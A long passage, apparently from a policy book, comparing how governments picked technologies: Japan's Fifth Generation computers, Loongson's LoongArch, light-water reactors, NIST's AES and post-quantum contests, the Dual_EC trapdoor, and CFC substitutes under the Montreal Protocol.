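Japan was more ambitious. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer rather than a rival to an existing one. The project's statement, *Aim of the Project*, describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the central function of future computing.

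In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, a programmer might enter the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chika's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When asked who Chika's grandparent is, the computer searches for facts that fit the rule and finds Aiko. With many facts, there are many possible searches, and a parallel machine can try several at once. The project therefore designed its language and processors together.

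The bet was reasonable in 1982, when companies were investing in expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by applying rules, and ordinary processors ran these programs slowly. MITI also limited its commitment by dividing the project into three stages, planning each at the end of the one before, and making the budget depend on progress. By the end it had spent 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

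The engineers built what they had promised. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's information processing society, calls the final system the world's fastest and largest computer for knowledge processing. But few companies wanted one, because ordinary processors had improved so much that a workstation could run many of the same programs, along with other software, at a fraction of the price.

Suppose a special machine starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months. The lead disappears in about five years unless the special machine improves too. Over a ten-year project, ordinary processors become about 100 times faster. Their makers can pay for these improvements because they sell millions of chips, while the special machine has only a few buyers to share its costs.

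Logic programming also could do less of what people wanted from intelligent machines than its supporters had hoped. Somebody had to write the facts and rules, and real knowledge was full of exceptions, which made this difficult however fast the inference was.

Still, the Fifth Generation was a less damaging mistake than its reputation suggests. MITI did not require anybody to buy the machines, so few users were left with an abandoned design, and Japan's manufacturers went on selling ordinary computers throughout. The project trained engineers and showed that parallel logic machines worked, but these machines did not become the next generation of computers.

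### China tries both courses

China is now following both courses that Soviet planners considered. Hygon makes processors that can run programs written for Intel's chips. *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the company's latest design is meant to compete with Intel in data centres. Loongson, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has instead designed its own instruction set, LoongArch. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, and a program prepared for one will not run directly on another.

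Loongson therefore needs software as well as chips. It offers translation programs that let its chips run software written for other processors, though they can slow that software down. In June 2026 it launched an open-source community with the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese software body. 陆's *我国在自主指令集领域发起的首个综合性开源社区启动* (2026) reports that Loongson's chairman, Hu Weiwu, wants LoongArch to become a third system beside ARM and x86, which Intel uses. The partners formally established the community in November, according to 快科技's *龙架构生态再提速！我国首个自主指令集综合开源社区成立* (2026).

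Programmers outside China have accepted the design. The main version of Linux supports it, and Debian, a widely used Linux system, plans to include it in its next major release, according to *Loongson*, a Russian Linux news page. The page also reports that German researchers found a flaw in two Loongson processors that lets an ordinary program read other programs' data.

Sales have been much less encouraging. A regulatory filing by 龙芯中科 (2026), as Loongson is called in Chinese, gives these figures:

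| Year | Revenue, million yuan | Net loss, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,201 | none (it made a profit) |
| 2023 | 506 | 329 |
| 2024 | 504 | 625 |
| 2025 | 635 | 455 |
| First half of 2026 | 272 | 224 |

Loongson attributes much of the fall to a slump in government purchasing. Sales of its chips for office computers and servers dropped from 657 million yuan in 2021 to 92 million in 2023. The company kept spending over 400 million yuan a year on research, which was about two thirds of its revenue in 2025. Hu promised several million yuan a year for the new community's hardware and conferences. That is small compared with the research budget, even though software is the harder part of the problem.

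Loongson is also looking for less demanding customers. *China's Loongson launches homegrown 16-core server CPU built on LoongArch architecture* (Uko, 2026) describes a low-power chip for small firms' file, database and web servers. Such a firm may need only a few common programs, so it is easier to win over than a bank with thirty years of software.

LoongArch gives China a processor design that no foreign government can withdraw. It is still unclear whether it is also a good commercial design, because so much of the demand has come from buyers with political reasons to choose it. China also supports Hygon, so it will at least be able to compare the two.

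### How a submarine engine reached the power station

A reactor has to slow down the neutrons that split uranium atoms, and it has to carry away the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both jobs, which keeps it compact. The gas-cooled reactors that Britain and France built in the 1950s slowed neutrons with graphite and carried heat away with carbon dioxide. They were much bigger, but they could run on natural uranium, so they did not need enriched fuel, whose supply the United States then dominated.

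Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. The Navy tried two kinds at sea. The *Nautilus*, which had a light-water reactor, sailed in 1955 and performed well. The *Seawolf*, whose reactor was cooled by liquid sodium, developed leaks, and the Navy later replaced its reactor with a light-water one.

This was a fair test of submarine engines. But when the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier, even though the compactness that ships needed had little value on land. Workers broke ground at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, within months, and the plant was running less than four years later, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*.

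Robin Cowan argues that the Navy's spending gave light-water reactors the head start that led to lock-in. NREL, an American energy laboratory, also describes the commercial light-water reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. The owner of a design might accept such losses to gain an early lead.

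Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. Britain and France promoted them for 15 years. But Spain placed the last order for a gas-graphite plant in 1967, and ten years later nobody was selling them, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. By the end of 1975, only Canada's heavy-water design survived as a potential competitor to light-water reactors.

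### Britain and France choose again

In 1965 Britain's state electricity board compared bids for a new nuclear station at Dungeness and chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), a British design, over an American light-water reactor. The board made a formal cost comparison but had little evidence to base it on. The only AGR that had been run produced about 30 megawatts of electricity, and each reactor at Dungeness was to produce about 600.

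Scaling up twentyfold exposed problems that calculations had not revealed, and Dungeness B did not supply electricity until 1983. Britain had meanwhile ordered more AGRs from rival groups of companies, each with its own version, so lessons from one site were of limited use at the next. No other country bought the design. The later stations worked much better, and some were still running in the 2020s. For Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, however, Britain chose an American-derived pressurised-water reactor (a kind of light-water reactor).

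France changed course sooner. Its atomic energy commission had developed the gas-graphite reactor, and de Gaulle valued the independence it offered. The state electricity company, EDF, had to pay for the power and thought light-water reactors would be cheaper. In 1969, after de Gaulle resigned, the government sided with EDF. French industry built pressurised-water reactors under licence from Westinghouse and gradually developed its own version of the design.

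From 1974, EDF ordered the licensed reactors in large batches of nearly identical units. Nuclear plants came to supply around three quarters of France's electricity, so the choice was a clear success as a way of building reactors quickly. Licensing a foreign reactor also gave France a more independent industry than insisting on a French company did in computers.

The drawback of standardisation is that if one reactor has a design flaw, its copies probably have it too. In 2022 EDF had to shut about a dozen reactors to inspect or repair cracked pipes, when Europe was already short of energy.

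### Was a safer reactor passed over?

Some critics think light-water reactors won at the expense of better designs. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) asserts that they blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". The critics' best argument concerns the heat that fuel keeps producing after a shutdown, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. A large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces around 30 megawatts several hours later, and without cooling its fuel can melt. Loss of cooling damaged the cores of light-water reactors at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

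Other designs handle this heat differently. From 1965 to 1969, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran an experimental reactor whose fuel was dissolved in molten salt and could drain into tanks in an emergency. In 2023, Chinese engineers cut off the active cooling at two small gas-cooled reactors, and both cooled down by themselves. This is evidence of an advantage, because few operators would risk the same test on a large light-water reactor.

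Defenders of light-water reactors answer that rival designs were also dangerous. Sodium burns on contact with air and reacts violently with water, and in 1966 some of the fuel melted in a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. Molten salt can corrode pipes, and it carries radioactive material around the whole circuit. An American gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, broke down so often that its owner closed it in 1989. Rickover had warned in 1953 that reactors always look simple, small and cheap on paper but are late and complicated when under construction.

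The Chinese reactors are also small, with less than a tenth of the heat output of a large light-water unit, and they used fuel that nobody could have supplied in 1955. They show that a reactor can be safer in one important respect, but not that a government could have had a safer and affordable one in time for the first power stations. The stronger criticism is that nobody compared reactor designs for power stations while the choice was still open. After 1964, Milton Shaw, who had led the Shippingport team, ran American reactor development.

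### The contest for a new cipher

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which chose the OSI network protocols that failed, did much better with ciphers. The government's earlier standard, DES, dated from 1977. IBM had designed it with secret advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking codes, and many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Its known weakness was a short, 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying possible keys until one worked.

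NIST wanted a replacement that people would trust, so it held an open contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES):

1. **Criteria.** In January 1997 NIST published draft requirements and asked for comments. The final version called for keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and NIST said it would judge security first, then cost and flexibility.
2. **Entries.** Anyone in the world could enter by June 1998, but had to publish the full design and let everyone use it free of charge if it won. NIST accepted 15 of the 21 entries.
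3. **Public attack.** Cryptographers tried to break each other's designs and presented their results at open conferences. Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, lasted less than a day after its presentation.
4. **Finalists.** In August 1999 NIST named five finalists and explained its reasons, then allowed another nine months for attacks and speed tests.
5. **Decision.** In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a long report on its reasons. The standard took effect in 2002.

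The rivals supplied most of the expertise. A team that found a flaw in a competitor's cipher improved its own chances and earned a reputation, and anyone could verify the flaw. NIST largely avoided Hayek's knowledge problem because it did not need to know in advance where the weaknesses were. Choosing a foreign design also made it harder to suspect that the American government had planted a secret weakness.

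The decision still required judgement, because all five finalists seemed secure. Serpent had a larger safety margin than Rijndael. It scrambles data in 32 rounds, and the best attacks worked only on versions cut down to nine. The best attacks on Rijndael with a 128-bit key reached seven of its ten rounds. But Rijndael was much faster in software, and NIST thought its margin adequate.

During the contest, NIST overlooked one danger because it assumed that looking up a value in a table takes the same time regardless of the value. On real processors the time varies slightly, and in 2005 researchers recovered AES keys by measuring the differences. The cipher itself was sound, and programmers could fix the problem by writing the software differently or using instructions that chip makers later added.

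The losing teams had wasted some work, but hardly anyone was left relying on a rejected cipher, because few people had used the candidates before the decision. Two losing finalists, Serpent and Twofish, are still available in some disk encryption programs.

### Post-quantum methods and the fall of SIKE

AES requires both parties to have the same secret key. Computers agree on that key over the internet using public-key methods, which a large quantum computer could break. In December 2016 NIST opened a second contest, for public-key methods that would resist quantum computers. NIST planned for more failures this time because the field was newer and the mathematics more varied.

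| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | 82 entries, of which NIST accepted 69 |
| January 2019 | 26 candidates left |
| July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 reserves |
| July 2022 | 4 winners, and 4 candidates kept for further study |
| August 2024 | First three standards published |
| March 2025 | HQC chosen as a reserve |

SIKE was one of the four designs that NIST kept for further study in July 2022. It hid a secret in a path between elliptic curves, and its small keys made it attractive. The idea behind it dated from 2011, and nobody had found a serious flaw. Less than four weeks after NIST's announcement, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE's public keys had to contain extra information for the method to work, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem that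 Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 to recover the secret from that information.

Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, also failed late. In February 2022 Ward Beullens broke it in a weekend on a laptop. Both Rainbow and SIKE had survived more than four years of the contest. How long a design is examined matters less than how many people have the right expertise, and relatively few cryptographers knew the mathematics used to break SIKE.

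The damage was small because NIST had not yet standardised either design. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have needed to break both.

NIST also keeps backups that rely on different mathematics. Its main method for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its backup, HQC, relies on error-correcting codes. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing within twenty years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both relied on the same problem, one discovery could break them together, and the chance of both failing could be close to 5%.

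Reserve designs also helped in negotiations. When NIST chose the design that became ML-KEM, it had not yet completed agreements with holders of related patents. It announced that it might choose NTRU, a losing finalist, instead if they did not sign by the end of 2022. Korea had no comparable alternative when it bargained with Qualcomm.

New attacks can still appear after a standard is published, and AI systems may find some of them. To judge a new attack, officials need to know how much computation it takes against the key sizes in use. An attack that is faster only for enormous problems may not weaken a cipher in practice. One that halves the effective key length of ML-KEM would be a reason to move to longer keys or to HQC. Castryck and Decru's result was easy to judge because they published a program that recovered keys.

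### Dual_EC, the generator without a contest

In 2006, between the two contests, NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers. Encryption programs make their keys from these numbers, so anyone who can predict them can read encrypted messages without breaking the cipher. One of the four methods, Dual_EC, came from the NSA.

Dual_EC uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is not feasible. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it computes

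new s = x(s·P), output = x(new s·Q),

where x(...) means a point's horizontal coordinate, and it drops 16 bits from the output.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d·Q. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 values of the missing bits, and recovers the point s·Q. Multiplying it by d gives

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P,

and the horizontal coordinate of s·P is the generator's next secret number. From then on, every output is predictable.

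Cryptographers had already noticed that Dual_EC was slow and that its output was slightly biased. In August 2007 two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how a trapdoor in it could work, but NIST kept the method. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew d, the secret number needed to use the trapdoor.

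Outsiders could read the Dual_EC standard and comment on it, just as they could with AES. But no rival teams were trying to eliminate Dual_EC, and NIST did not have to explain why it was better than the alternatives. A valid objection could therefore go unanswered for six years. Most users avoided Dual_EC because the standard also listed three faster methods. RSA Security's customers were more exposed because the company had made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million. RSA denied knowingly including a weakness.

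### Borrowing the procedure for other technologies

Ciphers are unusually well suited to an open contest. A complete design fits in a document, attacking it takes little more than time, and a successful attack is hard to dispute. A reactor can cost billions to build, and its worst faults may take decades to appear. If a ministry invited outsiders to attack 15 reactor designs, it would receive only calculations, which can reveal very little, as the British board found at Dungeness.

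NIST could also take its time with the AES contest, since people could meanwhile protect their data by applying DES three times with different keys. Delay was riskier in the second contest, because someone can record messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists.

A government can still borrow parts of the procedure. It can publish its criteria before it knows which candidate best meets them, as the Americans also did with high-definition television. It can make each developer supply a working prototype, and pay engineers from rival teams to look for faults. It should also check whether each design can be produced. Soviet officials, for example, could have compared the number of circuits each computer needed with the number their factories made.

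It may be most useful to compare a long research project with the ordinary product that people already buy. MITI could have run the same programs every year on its inference machines and on the best commercial workstation, then published the speeds and prices. The test would have cost very little, and officials would have seen how quickly their machines' lead was shrinking while they still had budgets to redirect.

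## Approving replacements for a banned technology: CFC substitutes

A government that bans a technology also has to decide how much to control its replacements, as governments did with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs, which went on sale around 1930, did not burn and were hardly toxic. By the 1980s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

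CFCs are so stable that they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this damage in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

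### A schedule for chemicals

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998, but it did not specify a replacement.

Each country could also decide which CFCs to give up first. The treaty weights each chemical by its ozone-depletion potential, the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, has a weight of 1, and CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8. A country that had to cut 80 weighted tonnes could give up 80 tonnes of refrigerant or 100 tonnes of solvent, whichever was cheaper.

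The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol* recognised that developing countries needed special provision, and the treaty gave them ten more years to comply. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol expected to revise its terms. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the schedule for a listed chemical, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and the change binds all parties without new ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Marine Mammal Commission, 1990) records that the parties tightened the schedules in London in June 1990 on the basis of these reviews. They agreed to end CFC use in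 industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

### Where governments did select

Governments had to play some part in choosing substitutes. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were already on sale, and because they contain hydrogen, most of what is released breaks down before reaching the stratosphere. In 1990 the parties labelled them transitional substances. In 1992 they set an end date of 2030 for industrial countries, and in 2007 they moved it to 2020, with an end date of 2030 for developing countries and small allowances for repairs. Companies that invested in HCFCs after 1992 knew that the chemicals would be phased out.

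Governments also selected substitutes through project approvals under the Multilateral Fund, which they set up in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs of conversion. In October 1993, at Germany's urging, the World Bank's finance committee decided that money could go to factories converting to hydrocarbons as well as those converting to HFC-134a, a new chemical without chlorine. Some factories used the Fund's money to switch from CFCs to HCFCs and later needed more money to switch again. In November 2026 the parties to the treaty agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

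The United States went furthest by keeping a list of which substitutes are acceptable for each use. Under its Significant New Alternatives Policy, which began in 1994, a company must notify the EPA before selling a new substitute. The agency compares the substitute's risks to the ozone layer, the climate and human safety with those of the alternatives for the same use. It then lists the substitute as acceptable, acceptable with conditions, or unacceptable. A flammable gas may be acceptable in a factory's cooling plant but not in a kitchen. The list can allow several options for each use, but a new option has to wait for approval.

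### From CFC-12 to HFOs

Global warming potential is the warming a kilogram of gas causes over 100 years, compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The table includes hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, and hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer type that breaks down in days or weeks.

| Refrigerant | Ozone-depletion potential | Global warming potential | Flammability | Main objection |
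|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | None | Destroys ozone |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | None | Still destroys some ozone, and warms the climate |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | None | Warms the climate |
| Isobutane (a hydrocarbon) | 0 | About 3 | High | Fire |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | About 1 | Mild | Turns into a persistent acid |

Each kilogram of HFC-134a causes about 87% less warming than a kilogram of CFC-12, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But demand for cooling kept growing, and by 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15% a year, mainly because companies were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

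### Greenfreeze and the American delay

In 1992 Greenpeace wanted to show that refrigerators needed neither CFCs nor HFCs. It found a partner in DKK Scharfenstein, a struggling East German factory later renamed Foron. Their refrigerator, the Greenfreeze, used a mixture of propane and isobutane as its refrigerant. The historian Sylvia Wölfel points out that West German manufacturers considered its CFC-free polystyrene insulation obsolete. The factory had kept using polystyrene because of shortages.

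Greenpeace collected 70,000 orders for the Greenfreeze in three weeks, and the first one left the factory in March 1993. Large manufacturers soon followed. Bosch-Siemens switched to hydrocarbons that year, then Electrolux, and in 1999 the Italian low-price maker Candy, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Review of CFC and HFC-free refrigerators worldwide*. Foron, which made the Greenfreeze, went bankrupt in 1996.

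American households waited much longer for refrigerators that use hydrocarbons. The EPA's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* accepted isobutane and a hydrocarbon blend called R-441A for household refrigerators only in December 2011. It also accepted propane for stand-alone shop refrigerators.

The fear of fire was reasonable. The 2011 rule allowed at most 57 grams of isobutane in a household refrigerator, which is about 24 litres of gas. Isobutane burns when it makes up about 1.8% to 8.4% of the air. If all 24 litres spread through a kitchen of 25 cubic metres, the concentration would be 0.1%, far too low to burn. Inside a closed 300-litre cabinet, it would be about 7%, and a spark from a thermostat could ignite the gas. American refrigerators were also larger than German ones, and more of them had electric defrost heaters. Manufacturers could make the electrical parts spark-proof,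 but had to redesign and test them.

Chemical producers had strong reasons to prefer HCFCs and HFCs. The Independent's *Cold comfort for future generations* reported that they had spent billions of pounds on these substitutes, hoping to keep the assured market they had enjoyed with CFCs. Open University's *Working with our environment* notes that suppliers who argued for these chemicals also owned some of the patents. Greenpeace, itself a party to the dispute, said the companies claimed that its campaign would disrupt food refrigeration.

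The dates suggest that neither explanation is enough. General Electric announced in 2008 that it would seek approval for isobutane, so the EPA's review accounts for about three years of the delay. For the 15 years before that, the big American manufacturers seem to have had little interest in seeking approval. They had already converted their factories to HFC-134a and feared lawsuits over fires. In 1993, Whirlpool used HFC-134a in the design that won a $30 million contest, run by electricity companies, for an efficient CFC-free refrigerator.

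The approved list probably added to the delay. Applicants must show that a substitute is safe. A company with a patented chemical can recover the cost of testing from later sales, but anyone can sell isobutane, so no supplier had much reason to pay for the tests. By 2011 people in other countries owned hundreds of millions of hydrocarbon refrigerators, and evidence about their safety had been available for years. A government that keeps such a list could pay for tests of unpatented substitutes itself, or accept foreign safety records.

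The EPA quickly relaxed its position on flammable refrigerants after 2011. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) accepted them for uses including vending machines and room air conditioners. EPA (2018) replaced most of the agency's own conditions for household refrigerators with an updated industry safety standard, which allows 150 grams of refrigerant.

The delay did less harm to the climate than the table might suggest. A refrigerator that leaked all 150 grams of its HFC-134a would warm the climate as much as about 215 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Running it for 15 years on 500 kilowatt-hours a year, at half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, would emit 3,750 kilograms. A hydrocarbon model that used 6% more electricity would have cancelled the benefit of avoiding the leak, though in practice hydrocarbon models were about as efficient.

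### Car air conditioning and TFA

Car air conditioners leak more than refrigerators because they have flexible hoses and the car shakes them. In 2006 the European Union banned refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150 in newly approved car models from 2011 and in all new cars from 2017. The limit ruled out HFC-134a, but the EU did not specify a replacement.

German carmakers first planned to use carbon dioxide, which easily met the limit but needed equipment that could withstand much higher pressure. Honeywell and DuPont then offered HFO-1234yf, which worked in nearly the same equipment as HFC-134a. Most carmakers chose it, so in practice the limit came close to requiring one patented chemical.

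Daimler objected, reporting in 2012 that the refrigerant had caught fire in a simulated leak onto a hot engine and produced hydrogen fluoride, a poisonous gas. It kept using HFC-134a in new models, and in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken the law by allowing this. By then Daimler had begun selling some cars with carbon dioxide systems, so the limit left an alternative for a company willing to pay for it.

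HFO-1234yf causes little warming because it breaks down so fast, but nearly all of it becomes trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain washes TFA into soil and water, where it hardly breaks down. TFA is one of the PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorine compounds often called forever chemicals. HFC-134a produces TFA too, but *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 9% of it becomes TFA. The paper estimates that HCFCs, HFCs and anaesthetic gases deposited 21,800 tonnes of TFA in 2022, up from 6,800 tonnes in 2000. Most of the 2022 total came from HFC-134a, so going back to it would not solve the problem.

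Estimates of how much TFA comes from the newer gas, HFO-1234yf, differ widely. University of Bristol's *Replacement ‘climate-friendly’ car refrigerant linked to rising forever chemical pollution in Europe* describes a model by Rayne Holland and colleagues. In the model, HFO-1234yf may already produce up to three quarters as much TFA as HFC-134a, even though the world still emits about 22 times as much HFC-134a. In parts of Europe, HFO-1234yf may deposit up to 3.6 times as much TFA as HFC-134a does.

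In a second paper, *Increasing and Widespread Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid from Global Emissions of HFO-1234yf*, the Lancaster team (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) estimates TFA deposition from car air conditioners at 3,700 tonnes in 2024, with a range of 1,600 to 6,400. That is about a quarter of the TFA their earlier model attributes to HFC-134a. Much of the gap probably comes from uncertainty about how much TFA HFC-134a produces, because the figure of three quarters assumes a low yield. The team finds that at least 86% of the TFA falls outside the region that emitted the gas, so no country can protect its water by acting alone.

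The danger to health is also disputed. Hart and colleagues note that present TFA levels are below known safe thresholds, though the toxicity data are limited. In June 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, according to TerraDaily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction*. The EU's food safety authority lowered the amount of TFA it considers safe in the diet (EFSA, 2026). Some of the TFA in food and water comes from pesticides, so a ban on HFO-1234yf would remove only part of it.

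The EU is considering a broad restriction on PFAS that could cover HFO-1234yf. Its chemicals agency expected to give a final opinion by the end of 2026. Chemours, a former DuPont business, makes the refrigerant, and the EU's own limit helped the company sell it. *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports that Chemours supports carmakers' requests for more time.

The industry group EPEE argues that it would be cheaper to build on the EU's existing rules for fluorinated gases by reducing leaks and recycling more refrigerant, according to Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026). The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe answers in *DUH entlarvt Falschaussagen der Chemieindustrie zur Beschränkung von PFAS* that 40,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year are still unregulated. Fixing leaks would reduce TFA whichever refrigerant a car uses. But European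 quotas limit HFCs by their warming effect, so they give companies no reason to use less of a gas that hardly warms the climate.

### The Kigali Amendment and the rules in 2026

HFCs do not destroy ozone, so the Montreal Protocol did not cover them at first. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the protocol to include them. Industrial countries must cut HFC use by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut it by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India must cut it by 85% by 2047. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

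The European Union went further in 2024 with a regulation that phases out HFCs by 2050. The United States had more trouble restricting them. In 2015 the EPA declared HFC-134a unacceptable for new cars and several other uses. Two years later a federal court ruled that the agency could stop companies from replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs, but could not use its list of substitutes to make companies that had already switched switch again. Congress had to pass a new law, the AIM Act of 2020, to cut HFC supply by 85% by 2036. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the EPA was carrying out the act (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

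The EPA had also set warming limits for particular kinds of equipment in 2023. In May 2026 it relaxed them, giving industries five more years to stop using HFCs (Chemnick 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*). In July, 18 states, Washington, D.C., and New York City sued over the change (SEJ 2026, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*). The refrigeration company Alta is suing because it thinks the agency did not relax the rules enough (McKenna 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

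Many American manufacturers also opposed the delay (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*). Trade associations warned that it would affect demand for refrigerants (Gray, 2026, *EPA Final Rule’s Impact on R-410A Deadlines*). In 2029, the AIM Act still cuts total HFC supply to 30% of its baseline, so a supermarket that buys an HFC system in 2028 will have to compete for a shrinking supply whenever the system leaks.

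### Ozone and climate benefits

By 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to WMO, the UN's weather agency, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reported that weather had increased ozone loss over Antarctica that year but that the long-term recovery was still on track.

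The Daily Star's *Ozone layer on track to recovery within 4 decades* reports that the same assessment estimated that phasing out ozone-depleting substances will avoid up to 1°C of warming by mid-century. The estimate assumes that their use would otherwise have grown by about 3% a year, or almost sixfold in 60 years. Some companies would surely have found other chemicals without a treaty, so 1°C is better read as an upper limit. The Kigali Amendment should avoid another 0.1°C by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

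These forecasts depend on honest reporting. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although no country reported making it. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. The air contains more of it than countries' reports account for, and at the November 2026 meeting the parties still could not explain why.

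### Regrettable substitution

Regrettable substitution means replacing a harmful technology with one that proves harmful in another way. CFCs were an early example, since they replaced refrigerants that poisoned people. HFCs are a milder example, because they were better than CFCs for both the ozone layer and the climate.

Ignorance only partly explains these choices. Scientists knew by 1990 that HFCs were greenhouse gases, and Hart and colleagues cite a 1995 model of TFA formation, published more than a decade before the first car with HFO-1234yf. But the Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals based on their damage to ozone, and the European limit for cars was based on warming, so companies looked for chemicals that met the limit in force. An official who sets such a limit can at least ask what each likely substitute breaks down into and how long the resulting chemicals last.

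The treaty worked better in the face of these surprises than a fixed choice would have. If the parties had required everyone in 1987 to adopt the most promising substitute, which might well have been HFC-134a, the Greenfreeze would have been illegal, and nobody could have learned from millions of hydrocarbon refrigerators whether the fear of fire was justified. Every country's factories would also have depended on a chemical that the parties later had to restrict. Because the treaty restricted harmful substances one group at a time, a company with a better substitute could sell it wherever national rules allowed. The expert panels kept reporting on new substitutes, and the Fund helped poorer countries pay for later changes.

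Revision was still slow. The Kigali Amendment came 29 years after the original treaty, and refrigerators and air conditioners often last 15 years or more, so old chemicals keep leaking long after factories stop using them. The parties may also be unable to extend the treaty any further. They justified adding HFCs partly by arguing that changes in the climate affect the ozone layer. That argument hardly applies to an acid in drinking water, so any limits on HFOs will probably have to come from chemicals law, like the restriction the EU is considering.

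## Keeping a way out: corn ethanol in the United States

The American law on ethanol, the Renewable Fuel Standard, has proved much harder to change than the ozone treaty, which countries have revised many times. The law requires oil companies to use biofuels. Congress passed it in 2005 and greatly enlarged it in 2007, hoping to reduce oil imports, help farmers and cut greenhouse gas emissions. Roughly a third of American corn now goes into biofuels, mostly ethanol that oil companies mix into petrol.

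### Volumes, categories and credits

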